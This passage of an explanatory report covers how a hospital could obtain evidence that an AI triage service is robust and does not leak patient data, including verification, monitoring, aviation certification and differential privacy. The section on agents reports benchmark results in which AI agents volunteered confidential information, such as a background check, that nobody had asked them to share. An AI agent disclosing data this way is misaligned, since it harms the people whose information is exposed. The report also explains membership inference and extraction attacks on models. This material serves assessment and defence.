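Here $f_i(x')$ is the network's score for answer $i$, and $B_p(x,\varepsilon)$ contains every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, where $p$ indicates how distance is measured. In the example above, $x$ is the point $a=0.5$, $b=0.2$, and each measurement may change by up to $\varepsilon=0.1$. Verifiers can also handle more general statements of the form "every input that meets condition A gives an output that meets condition B".

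### Why exact proofs become infeasible

Tracking a separate range for each neuron soon gives bounds that are too wide. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a small example network with two inputs between −1 and 1. One neuron takes the sum of the inputs and another takes their difference, and both replace negative results with 0. Each can reach 2, but not both at once. A neuron in the next layer adds the first to three times the second. A verifier that tracks only the separate ranges computes a maximum of 8 for this neuron, although the true maximum is 6. The verifier is still sound, meaning it never approves a false property, but with bounds this loose it may return "unknown" for a true one.

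To get an exact answer, the verifier has to split the problem into cases. A neuron of this type either outputs 0 or passes its input on unchanged, and it is easy to handle once the sign of the input is known. If the sign could be either, the verifier has to consider both cases, so 30 such neurons can produce more than a billion combinations. Good tools rule out most of them early, but no known method can do so for every network. One set of test problems turns logic puzzles, which ask whether some choice of yes or no for each variable satisfies a list of conditions, into networks with a single hidden layer. A program that could verify every network quickly could therefore solve all these puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

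*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with an average time limit of a little over two minutes. It proved that the property held in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108.

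That 94% success rate does not carry over to the networks a hospital might buy. The people who proposed the problems chose many of them to suit the tools, and the competing teams voted on which to include in the main track. The largest network had 138 million parameters and classified images. Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify. The two transformers in the competition's transformer benchmark had two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and the problems allowed each colour value in the image to change by at most one level out of 255. Today's large language models have at least a million times as many parameters as those two transformers.

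Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly. Its answer was both correct and provably stable for 66.0% of them when colour values could change by two levels. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of eight levels, classified 57.2% correctly, and its answer was both correct and provably stable for 35.5%. A triage provider that insisted on a provable model might miss urgent patients more often.

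The assessor also has to trust the verification program. Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the tool in fourth place did so 94 times. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. To check a claim that none exists, the assessor needs a proof record that a separate program can verify, which the organisers hope to require eventually. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a case very close to the threshold may fall on the other side of it on the hospital's machines.

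### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for models of any size, but its guarantee is statistical. The service adds random noise to an input, runs the model on many noisy copies and returns the most common answer. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that this answer stays the same for any change to the input smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

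where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is the probability that a noisy run gives the most common answer, and $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ about −1.28. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

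The formula works because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs largely overlap. If someone moves the input by a distance $r$, the probability of the top answer falls at worst to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$, and that of the runner-up rises at worst to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/\sigma)$. These bounds are equal at $r=R$. They don't depend on how the model works inside, so the assessor needs only black-box access.

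For a small colour photograph made up of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.64 equals changing every number by about three levels out of 255. A larger radius requires either more noise, which can hide details the model needs, or more consistent answers from the model. The assessor has to estimate that consistency from a sample. If 1,000 noisy runs all agree, the $3/n$ bound gives a $p_A$ of at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and a radius of about 1.4. If 100,000 runs all agree, the radius rises only to about 2.0.

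The guarantee applies to the smoothed service, not to the original model. The provider would have to add noise and take a majority vote for every patient, which multiplies the computation needed for each ranking.

The method can't be applied directly to a nurse's note, because numbers can't be added to words. Researchers have adapted it to text by randomly deleting or replacing words, so that the guarantee covers any change to a few words. In triage, that would often be the wrong guarantee, because "chest pain" and "no chest pain" differ by only one word but should lead to different rankings.

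### Properties that nobody can write down

A triage service that gives every patient the lowest priority is perfectly robust, because its output never changes. But the hospital wants the sickest patient to be seen first, and nobody knows how to express that as a condition on the words of a note. An exact definition of "sickest" for every possible note would itself be a triage program, and the hospital would then hardly need a learned model.

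Aviation engineers have the same difficulty with runways. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that no written requirement can describe every way a runway may look in different weather and light or through different sensors. Developers instead collect millions of images and hope the data will cover what the requirements leave out. That may produce a good runway detector, but it doesn't give a verifier a statement to prove.

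Supporters of partial specifications reply that a useful proof does not need a complete definition of good behaviour. Ladner and colleagues describe several examples. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last, with three kinds of property to prove: small errors in the sensor readings should change the estimate only slightly, a shift in the readings in one direction should move the estimate in the right direction, and readings within certain ranges should give an estimate within an expected range. Another group tries to prove that a network's plans for the output of power stations never violate limits, such as the capacity of a transmission line, by more than a set tolerance.

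A similar approach could work for the parts of triage that use numbers. If nurses enter blood oxygen in its own field, an assessor could ask for a proof that lower oxygen never lowers a patient's priority when everything else stays the same. The single neuron above has this kind of property. Raising $a$ either raises $y$ or leaves it at 0, whatever the value of $b$, so the proof covers every possible patient, not just those near one example.

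The reply is partly convincing. Each such proof completely rules out one kind of fault, and if a counterexample makes the proof fail, the hospital has a specific defect to show the provider. But nobody can tell when the list of properties is long enough. The properties that are easy to write also tend to concern measurements, while the reason for using a language model is that much of the information is in free text. A model could satisfy every property on the list and still give low priority to patients with short notes.

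One set of problems in the competition does involve language. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a much smaller network uses these to decide, for example, whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. The researchers generate rewrites of a sentence, find the smallest box that contains the numbers for all of them, and ask for a proof that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Such a proof covers infinitely many points in addition to the generated rewrites, but it does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and other rewrites may fall outside the box. The researchers suggest using networks verified this way to screen inputs to a larger system.

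### Restricting the conditions of use

The provider can limit a service to conditions under which good evidence shows that it works. Aviation engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) treats this domain as crucial to the developer's argument, because it determines where the model must perform as expected and which data the developer should collect.

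For triage, the domain might be adults whose notes are in English and include a pulse and a blood oxygen reading. A few lines of ordinary code can refuse all other cases, and an assessor can certify from those lines that the service never ranks a patient with a recorded age under 18. Testing is still needed to show whether it ranks adults well, but the sample no longer has to include children.

Developers can leave gaps in such a domain without noticing. In *Getting to trust AI*, Flaherty describes a trial in which an autonomous Royal Navy vessel, crossing an empty stretch of water at speed on a clear day, suddenly stopped just before a helicopter flew past its bow at a height of 100 feet. The helicopter was transmitting on the system that ships use to report their positions, and the vessel had apparently treated it as another vessel doing 100 knots. The data was correct, but the vessel's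 software relied on the assumption that anything using that system would be on the water.

An open-ended language service has no comparable fields to check. A provider may declare that its assistant is not for medical emergencies, but people can describe an emergency in too many ways to list, often without realising that it is one. Recognising these emergencies takes another learned model, which the assessor would also have to test.

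### Checking outputs with a simple component

A stronger guarantee is possible if a simple program can override the model's output. Suppose that after the model ranks the patients, the triage service applies a rule that moves anyone with a recorded blood oxygen below 90% into the top group. The assessor can read that rule, confirm that nothing later changes the order, and certify that no such patient ever ranks lower. This guarantee holds for any model, so it is one of the few that will still apply after the provider retrains the model in June.

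The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that a tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such checks, EASA wants the tool assessed in proportion to the risk.

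This works best when an answer is easier to check than to produce, as with a plan for a power grid. Triage only partly meets that condition. The oxygen rule protects patients with a bad reading, but it does nothing for a pregnant patient whose only warning sign is the phrase "head splitting since breakfast". Too many rules would also put so many patients in the top group that the ranking would be useless.

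A simple program can enforce narrow limits on a model that produces free text. It can block a reply that contains a patient number or recommends more than the maximum dose of a listed drug, and it can prevent an agent from sending messages outside the hospital. But no such program can tell whether a paragraph of medical advice is safe. If the provider uses a second language model to judge the advice, the assessor must deal with two unexplained models, which may miss the same errors.

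### Handing over to a backup

In control engineering, a complex controller can run alongside a simpler one that engineers have verified. A monitor hands control to the simpler one before the system reaches a state it could not recover from. The assessor then has to establish that the monitor reacts in time, that the switch works, and that the backup can handle any situation in which it might take over. The assessor can check these things without understanding the complex controller.

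The hospital already has a backup, because nurses ranked patients before the service arrived. An assessor could certify that nurses take over within a minute if the service stops responding or suddenly ranks far more patients as low priority than usual. The hospital would need to keep enough nurses in practice to do this on a busy night. However, monitoring for such changes would catch only large ones and would miss a single misranked patient, because that entry looks like any other on the list.

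Backups also require a safe state to return to. An aircraft in flight can't stop the way a boat in open water can. A language service that talks to patients directly may have given harmful advice before a monitor flags it, and an agent can't take back an email it has sent. A provider can reduce this risk by holding each reply or action until a check finishes, but only if the check can detect the harm.

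### Abstaining when uncertain

The service can also leave patients unranked when the model is uncertain about them and pass them to a nurse. An assessor can test this without knowing where the uncertainty comes from. Suppose the provider fixes the cut-off in advance, and the service passes on 600 of 3,000 urgent cases. If it ranks the other 2,400 correctly, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate for the cases it handles is about 0.13%. The certificate should also give the share of cases passed on, because a service could avoid all misses by passing on every case.

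The model's most dangerous errors may be those it makes with confidence. If it learned that short notes mean mild complaints, it can give a low uncertainty estimate for a short note about a serious complaint. Developers therefore also look for inputs that differ from the training data. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a study with the company Daedalean of a network that detects other aircraft, includes both uncertainty estimates and the detection of unfamiliar inputs in its safety assessment. Neither method would help with the short note if the training data contained many short notes.

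In a language service, it is often unclear what the uncertainty is about. A model assigns a probability to each word, but that probability may be low only because either "physician" or "doctor" would fit, and it may be high for the wording of a false statement. A long answer can also contain ten claims, and abstaining from the whole answer because one is doubtful would make the service much less useful.

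### How aviation combines these methods

Aviation has one of the most detailed frameworks for certifying learned models, although in 2026 much of it is still a proposal. EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. They are detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public comment period ended in March and that EASA had not responded to the comments by 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

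Until there are final rules, EASA uses concept papers. EASA describes its March 2024 guidance as not definitive, but can refer to it in individual certification projects. The guidance covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them (Level 2). In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next issue, which adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and "advanced automation" (Level 3), where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publication Halldale, reports that the assurance requirements will depend on a system's level of authority and its effect on safety.

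EASA asks developers for learning assurance, which is evidence about both the model and the process that produced it. It does not ask them to trace each output back through the network's parameters. Developers have to define the intended function and operating conditions, show how they selected and labelled the data and why the data are representative, and verify that the model performs well enough on new data and under disturbances. The safety assessment of the aircraft or other system uses this evidence, and monitoring continues after approval.

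Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and the matching tests coming up the other. Flaherty describes how learned models turn the V into a W, with extra strokes for data management, training and the properties of the trained model. The developer must then show that the model keeps those properties on the flight computer, which has limited memory and speed. The parameters are fixed before use, which matters for certification because a model that kept learning in flight would no longer be the one the assessor examined.

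The last step can fail because of secrecy. Neural networks often run on graphics processors, whose makers treat much of the documentation as a trade secret. Flaherty mentions one with 650 kilobytes of built-in code that controls power management and other functions. Without the manufacturer's help, nobody can predict how that code will react to the conditions on board. An assessor could therefore have full access to a model and still lack information about the hardware that runs it. The current advice is to use programmable chips whose code engineers can trace.

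For explainability, EASA requires only that users, companies and authorities have enough information to understand a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs. The level of explanation depends on the situation. Vidot and colleagues point out that a designer, an authority, a pilot and an accident investigator may each need a different explanation. For example, a pilot has to decide within seconds whether to trust a warning, while an investigator can spend months on recorded data.

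The framework's remaining part, safety risk mitigation, allows for limits around the model in case explanation and assurance are not enough. *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, describes the same framework and refers to reducing the residual risk of the "AI black box". This approach to opacity is sensible because it treats what nobody understands about the model as a risk that the rest of the aircraft has to contain.

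A hospital could adopt much of this, including the fixed model, the declared conditions of use and the evidence about data, but the containment would be harder to copy. A network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision may receive only five numbers about the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can write conditions on those numbers and prove that the network meets them, whereas the triage service receives whatever a nurse types. EASA also still has work to do on such systems, and its September 2026 conference in Cologne included large language models as a research topic.

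## How can anyone show that a system does not leak sensitive information?

The hospital also wants the certificate to cover leaks, so that nothing in a patient's notes reaches a person with no right to see it. A filter that blocks patient numbers would let through "the head teacher at the village school, brought in after an overdose", which identifies the patient to everyone in the village.

Information can leak from the triage service in three ways. The model may repeat parts of notes it memorised during training. It may infer something that nobody wrote down, such as a pregnancy. The service may also pass on material it handles in use, such as this morning's notes or a file an agent has permission to open. Each needs its own evidence, because a model that memorised nothing can still guess a diagnosis or send a file to the wrong person.

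### Removing names

Even if a provider removes all names before training, people may still be identifiable from the remaining data. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney matched a database of medical records without names to the public voter register and found the records of the governor of Massachusetts. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the case in draft guidance from December 2023. Sweeney used only gender, postcode and date of birth, which together single out 87% of Americans. A nurse's note usually contains far more detail than those three fields.

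Removing names also does not stop analysts from inferring sensitive facts from the remaining data. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) describes how researchers analysed monitoring data from premature babies and found patterns that indicated dangerous conditions before any symptoms appeared. Doctors now use these patterns to save lives, but similar patterns in other data can indicate someone's political views or sexual preferences. Müller argues that analysts cannot guarantee anonymity because they cannot know everything a large dataset might reveal.

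An assessor therefore cannot certify that nobody can infer anything, but can choose particular facts, such as pregnancy or HIV status, and measure how well someone could guess them from the service's output. A service that writes a paragraph about each patient gives an observer much more evidence than one that returns only a position in a queue.

### What a security certificate covers

The provider may already have a security certificate, for instance under ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known standard for managing information security. For this certificate, an auditor examines how the organisation controls risks to its information, including who can open which files and how it protects stored data. The audit could show that only three engineers can open the training notes.

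However, the model has processed all of those notes and answers anyone with an account. It could repeat one even if every access control works as intended. Access controls restrict who can open stored data, such as a file or a database, but a model composes its answer on request, so there is no stored answer to restrict.

The same applies to an agent that has permission to read a patient's file and then quotes it in an email to a supplier. The hospital still needs the security certificate, because a thief could copy the original notes without questioning the model. But the certificate is evidence only about storage and access, so the hospital needs separate evidence about what the model may reveal.

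### Measuring what a model memorised

The most direct test is extraction, in which the tester gives the model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it produces the rest. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) at Google ran this test on about a million samples of training text. They supplied 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each sample and compared the model's next 50 with the original. They counted a perfect match as exact memorisation and a match with up to 10% of edits as approximate memorisation. These definitions are precise enough for another laboratory to repeat the test.

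An extraction rate has to be compared with a baseline, though. Thousands of notes contain "denies chest pain, no shortness of breath", and a good model will complete that phrase whether or not it has seen a particular patient's note. The tester should therefore run the same test on notes the model never saw. Only the difference between the two rates is evidence of memorisation.

In a membership inference test, the tester doesn't have to recover a record's text, only decide from the model's behaviour whether the record was in the training data. The record has an even chance of having been included. Testers often look at how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to be better at predicting text they were trained on. Confirming that a record was included can itself do harm. If a provider trained its model only on patients who had taken an overdose, knowing that someone's record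 was in the data would be enough to embarrass them.

Most attacks give each record a score, and the tester chooses a threshold above which a record counts as training data. The detection rate is the share of training records, called members, that score above the threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of other records that do. Researchers often summarise the results across all thresholds in one number, the AUC, which is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

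The AUC can hide exactly the cases that matter. Suppose an attack recognises 1% of training patients with certainty and guesses about everyone else. Its AUC is

$$0.01\times 1+0.99\times 0.5=0.505$$

If the training data covered 200,000 patients, the attack would expose 2,000 of them, even though its results look like guessing. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, its detection rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times what guessing achieves, so testers should report the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate.

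A low false-alarm rate also matters because most candidates are usually not members. Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training data. An attack that detects 20% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate flags 20 members and 99 non-members, so most of the people it flags were not in the training data. If it could detect as many members at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it would flag only about one non-member.

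### Comparison sets that gave the answer away

Several studies of language models reported membership attacks whose success had little to do with the models. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a popular test set in which the members were Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and the non-members were written after the start of 2023. The two groups differ in subject and style, so a program can separate them without using the language model. Debeshee Das and colleagues showed this with a classifier that only counted words. It detected 94.7% of the members at a false-alarm rate of 5%, far more than the best attack on the same test set.

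Careful cleaning can introduce the same fault. Some researchers removed non-members that overlapped with the training data, to make sure the rest were new to the model. Wang and colleagues point out that this treats the two groups differently. If two near-identical rare documents are both in the training data, removing duplicates leaves only one among the members, but if both are in the held-back data, both remain among the non-members, because the researchers compared those only with the training data. A word-counting classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some of these cleaned sets.

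Wang and colleagues instead used the order in which a model reads its training data. Developers shuffle the data first, so the texts a model reads before a given moment resemble those it reads afterwards. For a copy of the model saved at that moment, the earlier texts are members and the later ones are not. Classifiers without access to the model scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on these sets, as expected when the two sets are alike. The researchers then ran six published attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

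Flawed comparisons remain common. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences between members and non-members in most of the recent text and image test sets it examined. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer benchmark that matches the two groups on three characteristics and covers the later stages of training as well as the first.

For the triage service, members from 2023 and non-members from 2026 would be a poor choice, because nurses may have adopted a new template in between. The provider should set aside some notes at random before training, and the assessor should check that a classifier without access to the model cannot distinguish them from the notes used for training. If it can, the membership results are not evidence for or against a leak, since an apparent leak may only reflect a change of template.

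### Why a failed attack proves little

Wang and colleagues' clean comparison does not show that language models are safe from membership inference, because it tested only attacks that take little compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried LiRA, an attack that takes a lot of compute. For each record, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and measures how well each predicts the record. The attacker then checks which group the target model resembles more.

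The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models, with up to a billion parameters, and used 128 of them in each of their main attacks. On models trained for a single pass over the usual amount of data for their size, LiRA reached AUCs between 0.547 and 0.699, which is modest but clearly better than guessing. An assessor who tried only attacks that need little compute could have found nothing and wrongly concluded that these models did not leak.

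Training one model twice on half of the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. This matters for triage because developers who adapt a general model to a small set of specialised notes often train it on those notes several times. Examples used late in training also tended to be more exposed, and these would include notes added at the end to specialise the model.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between which texts an attacker could extract and which ones membership inference could identify as training data. A provider therefore can't skip a membership test because an extraction test recovered few texts.

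*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) argues, by contrast, that researchers have overstated how well LiRA works. When developers take standard precautions against overfitting (fitting the training examples too closely), the attack loses much of its advantage and the model remains just as useful. The attack's positive results also become much less reliable when few of the records tested were in the training data.

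Both criticisms can be right, because the attack may be too unreliable for a criminal to use against a well-trained model and still be stronger than the tests a provider chose to run. An assessor who reports a failed attack should therefore name the attack, the access to the model that it used and the number of reference models. It is also reasonable to ask for a positive control, which is a deliberately leaky model on which the same test does find a leak.

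### A model trained on health records

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues included such a control in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026). They trained models with about 50 million parameters on the hospital records of 228,508 patients. Each record was a sequence of codes for diagnoses, medicines, test results and other events, and the models learned to predict what came next. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues had earlier proposed black-box tests for models of this kind in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025). In both studies, memorisation is difficult to distinguish from medical knowledge, because a model can predict insulin for a patient with diabetes without having memorised that patient's record.

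Stibbe and colleagues first gave the model up to 400 codes from a patient's record and asked it to predict the next 100. They did this for 3,000 patients from the training data and 3,000 others. Giving the model more codes improved its predictions for both groups. With 320 to 400 codes, it predicted the training patients' codes only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better than the other patients' codes.

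The researchers then tested whether the model would reveal a sensitive diagnosis, depression. They chose 300 training patients and 300 other patients, all 600 with depression in their records. They gave the model just enough of the beginning of each record to distinguish that patient from everyone else in the training data, and the model continued each record 20 times. At the checkpoint with the best predictions, depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others, so there was no sign that the model had memorized which patients had it.

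The study's control group suggests that a model can also disclose a diagnosis by inferring it. Among patients the model had never seen, depression appeared in 16.8% of continuations for those whose records included it and 12.0% for those whose records did not. The model could not have remembered either group, so it seems to have picked up faint signs of depression from the opening codes. The effect is weak, but no test for memorisation would count this kind of inference as a leak.

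In the most sensitive test, the researchers trained a second model on the same records after adding a random label, A or B, to the end of each one. Since the label has no medical meaning, a model can recover it only by memorizing the patient's record. Recovery for training patients rose from an AUC of 0.512 early in training to 0.549 at the best checkpoint, and stayed at chance for other patients. As a positive control, a model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients recovered their labels almost perfectly.

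The large model had therefore memorised something about its patients as a group, but the researchers found no reliable way to recover facts about a particular person. This is encouraging for models of this type, but it doesn't carry over directly to triage, because free text contains rare phrases that are easier to memorise than standard codes. The depression test was also limited, because its prompts were deliberately short and the diagnosis sometimes comes too late in a record for the continuation to reach it. An assessor can't plant labels after the model is trained, so the provider has to plan for such an audit beforehand.

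### Agents that share what they may open

A system can leak information it receives during use rather than during training. An agent that prepares a discharge letter may need to open the patient's file, but the letter's recipient may have no right to see most of the file. Researchers call the relevant standard contextual integrity, which means that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. For example, a patient's blood test result belongs in a message to their doctor but not in one to their employer.

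*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks in simulated applications such as email, calendars and shared documents. Each agent combined a language model with a framework, the software that lets the model use tools. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update for the hiring manager about a candidate. The agent found a confidential background check among the documents and included it, although nobody had asked for it.

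To decide what counted as a leak, the researchers had a language model judge whether sharing each piece of information was wrong, using three attitudes to privacy that ranged from strict to relaxed. They protected an item only if all three judgements were that sharing it was wrong, and checked the result against the text of a privacy law. Agents could complete each task using only the public information. The same language model later checked what each agent had sent for protected items, and the researchers report that its verdicts agreed closely with people's.

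On a single run, the agents leaked information in 32.5% to 94.4% of the tasks, depending on the agent. The researchers kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak, so these figures don't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary work. They do show, as the joint Singaporean and Korean exercise did, that an agent can complete its tasks and still leak information. Every agent completed at least 93.8% of the tasks, and the one that leaked most often completed 99.0%.

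Other results from the same study bear on how an assessor should test:

- The framework matters as well as the model. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks with one framework and 43.6% with another, so a test of the model alone would not settle what the hospital's agent will do.
- One run is too few. Over five runs of each task, the share with at least one leak rose from 32.5% to 46.0% for the agent that leaked least.
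- Agents protected obvious secrets best. On average they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 84.7% of personal preferences and 76.5% of booking details.

The last result suggests that simple filters are of limited use. They can easily recognise a card number, which agents already protect fairly well, but no fixed pattern matches the fact that a patient prefers not to see her husband.

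*CI-Work* (2026), a separate test of workplace agents with older models, found that the agents broke privacy norms in 15.8% to 50.87% of cases, and more often in messages to superiors than to subordinates. An assessor of a hospital agent could therefore test it with requests from senior managers as well as from outsiders.

Guo and colleagues did not give the agents the privacy rules during the test, so clear instructions might have helped. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) offers some evidence on this from tests of 10 agents on 1,182 cases, which examined what the agents collected as well as what they disclosed. The agents widely collected more sensitive information than their tasks required, and instructions in the prompt prevented only a small part of this excess collection.

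Limiting what the agent can open is a more dependable remedy. If the software that books beds can read a patient's ward and expected discharge date but not the notes, it cannot quote the notes, and an assessor can confirm this by checking its permissions. Where an agent does need the notes, the assessor can count how often it opens files that the task did not require. This count gives early warning of leaks, because an agent has to read sensitive information before it can reveal it.

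### When a model counts as anonymous

For memorised records, European law offers something close to a pass mark. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous information. In 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, whether a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers that it depends on the model, and sets two conditions. Both of the following must be insignificantly likely:

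- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

The authority must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", by the provider or anyone else. Which means are likely depends on the cost, the time, the available technology and who can access the model. A model that anyone can download therefore needs stronger evidence than one that only employees can use. The authority must also consider unintended disclosure, so a provider cannot rely entirely on keeping the model's parameters on its own servers.

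A model that imitates a particular person's voice, or one meant to answer questions about people in its training data, can never qualify because it contains personal data by design.

The EDPB lists evidence that an authority may consider, without treating any item as conclusive. For the triage service, it would include:

- how the provider chose its sources, and how it reduced and filtered the personal data in them;
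- whether the training method limits overfitting and protects privacy, with differential privacy as the example;
- reports of audits and code reviews that show the provider built the model as planned;
- tests of resistance to membership inference, extraction and related attacks, with who ran them, when and how;
- filters on the model's output. These can reduce what someone obtains from queries, but they don't help if an attacker has the parameters.

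A provider that submits only successful tests will probably not meet the conditions. According to the EDPB, passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only "to those attacks". The results of Hayes and colleagues justify this caution.

The Opinion sets no numerical limit, so a certifier has to decide what "insignificant" means. The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a low average is not enough. The health-record study found almost no leakage on average, but a few patients could still be badly exposed. Both conditions concern only the people in the training data, so a model that meets them may still infer things about new patients or mishandle their notes. The GDPR continues to apply to personal data that the service processes in use.

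### A limit for every patient

Differential privacy is the one item on the EDPB's list that can give a mathematical limit for every person in the data. It describes the training process, which must include some randomness. Take any two data sets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ only in one person's data. A training process $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

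$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2)\in S]+\delta$$

The condition must also hold with $D_1$ and $D_2$ swapped. Any model that training produces would therefore have been almost as likely without this patient's data. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the closer the two probabilities must be.

The effect on an observer follows from Bayes' rule. Set $\delta$ to 0, and suppose that before seeing the model, the observer thinks there is a chance $\pi$ that a patient's record was in the data. The model can multiply the odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the observer's new probability is at most

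$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}\pi}{e^{\varepsilon}\pi+1-\pi}$$

With a prior chance of 1%, $\varepsilon=1$ limits the new probability to about 2.7%, while $\varepsilon=8$ limits it to about 97%. A real attacker may get nowhere near these limits, but a certificate based on $\varepsilon=8$ alone would give this patient only a very weak guarantee.

NIST's draft reports a consensus that $\varepsilon$ of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used values of up to 20. Experiments show that values at the high end do not always give meaningful protection, although they may in some situations.

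The allowance $\delta$ covers rare events in which the limit on the probabilities fails. NIST gives the example of a process that picks one of $n$ people at random and publishes that person's data in full. This process satisfies the definition when $\delta$ is greater than $1/n$. For 200,000 patients, a $\delta$ of one in 100,000 would permit it, so the provider needs a much smaller value.

An assessor also has to ask what counts as one person's data. If the provider applies the definition to single notes, a patient with one note gets the stated protection. For a patient with eight notes, the limits multiply, so $\varepsilon=1$ per note allows up to $\varepsilon=8$ for the patient. Patients who come to hospital most often, and who may be the most seriously ill, would have the weakest guarantee. According to NIST's draft, this choice, called the unit of privacy, is in many ways more important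 than $\varepsilon$.

The limits also add up over time. If the provider trains on the same notes in March and again in June, with $\varepsilon=1$ each time, someone who has both models can learn as much as $\varepsilon=2$ allows. A certificate should therefore state a total $\varepsilon$ for all the models the provider will train on those notes.

Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from using general patterns to infer things about individuals. If the training notes show that patients on a certain medicine are usually depressed, the model can infer that anyone who takes it is probably depressed, including people who were never in the data. Differential privacy also doesn't protect notes the service receives after training, such as this morning's.

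### Checking a claimed ε

A membership attack can show that a claimed value of $\varepsilon$ is false. Let $S$ be all the trained models for which the attack answers that a certain patient was in the data. The probability of $S$ is then the detection rate if the patient was in the data and the false-alarm rate if not. Putting these into the definition and rearranging gives

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\text{detection rate}-\delta}{\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

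If an attack detects 20% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate and $\delta$ is negligible, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 20$, or about 3. With $\varepsilon=1$, no attack could detect more than about 2.7% at that rate, so a provider that claimed $\varepsilon=1$ was wrong, perhaps because of a mistake in its program or its calculation.

The two rates are estimates, so the assessor has to allow for chance. Suppose the provider trains 1,000 small models with a planted record and 1,000 without it, and the attack reports the record as present for 200 of the first group and 10 of the second. With 95% confidence, the detection rate is at least 17.6% and the false-alarm rate at most 1.8%, which gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ of about 2.3 instead of 3. That still refutes a claim of $\varepsilon=1$. Training a large model 2,000 times is impractical, but testing small models can expose a mistake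 in the training program they share with the large one. Other methods plant many records and need only one training run, but their statistics are more complicated.

No attack can confirm a claimed $\varepsilon$. If the best attack tried yields a lower bound of 0.1, the true value could still be 8, because a better attack may exist. To support the claim, an assessor has to check that the training program follows the proof. NIST compares writing such programs to writing cryptography, which is easy to get wrong, and recommends using existing libraries.

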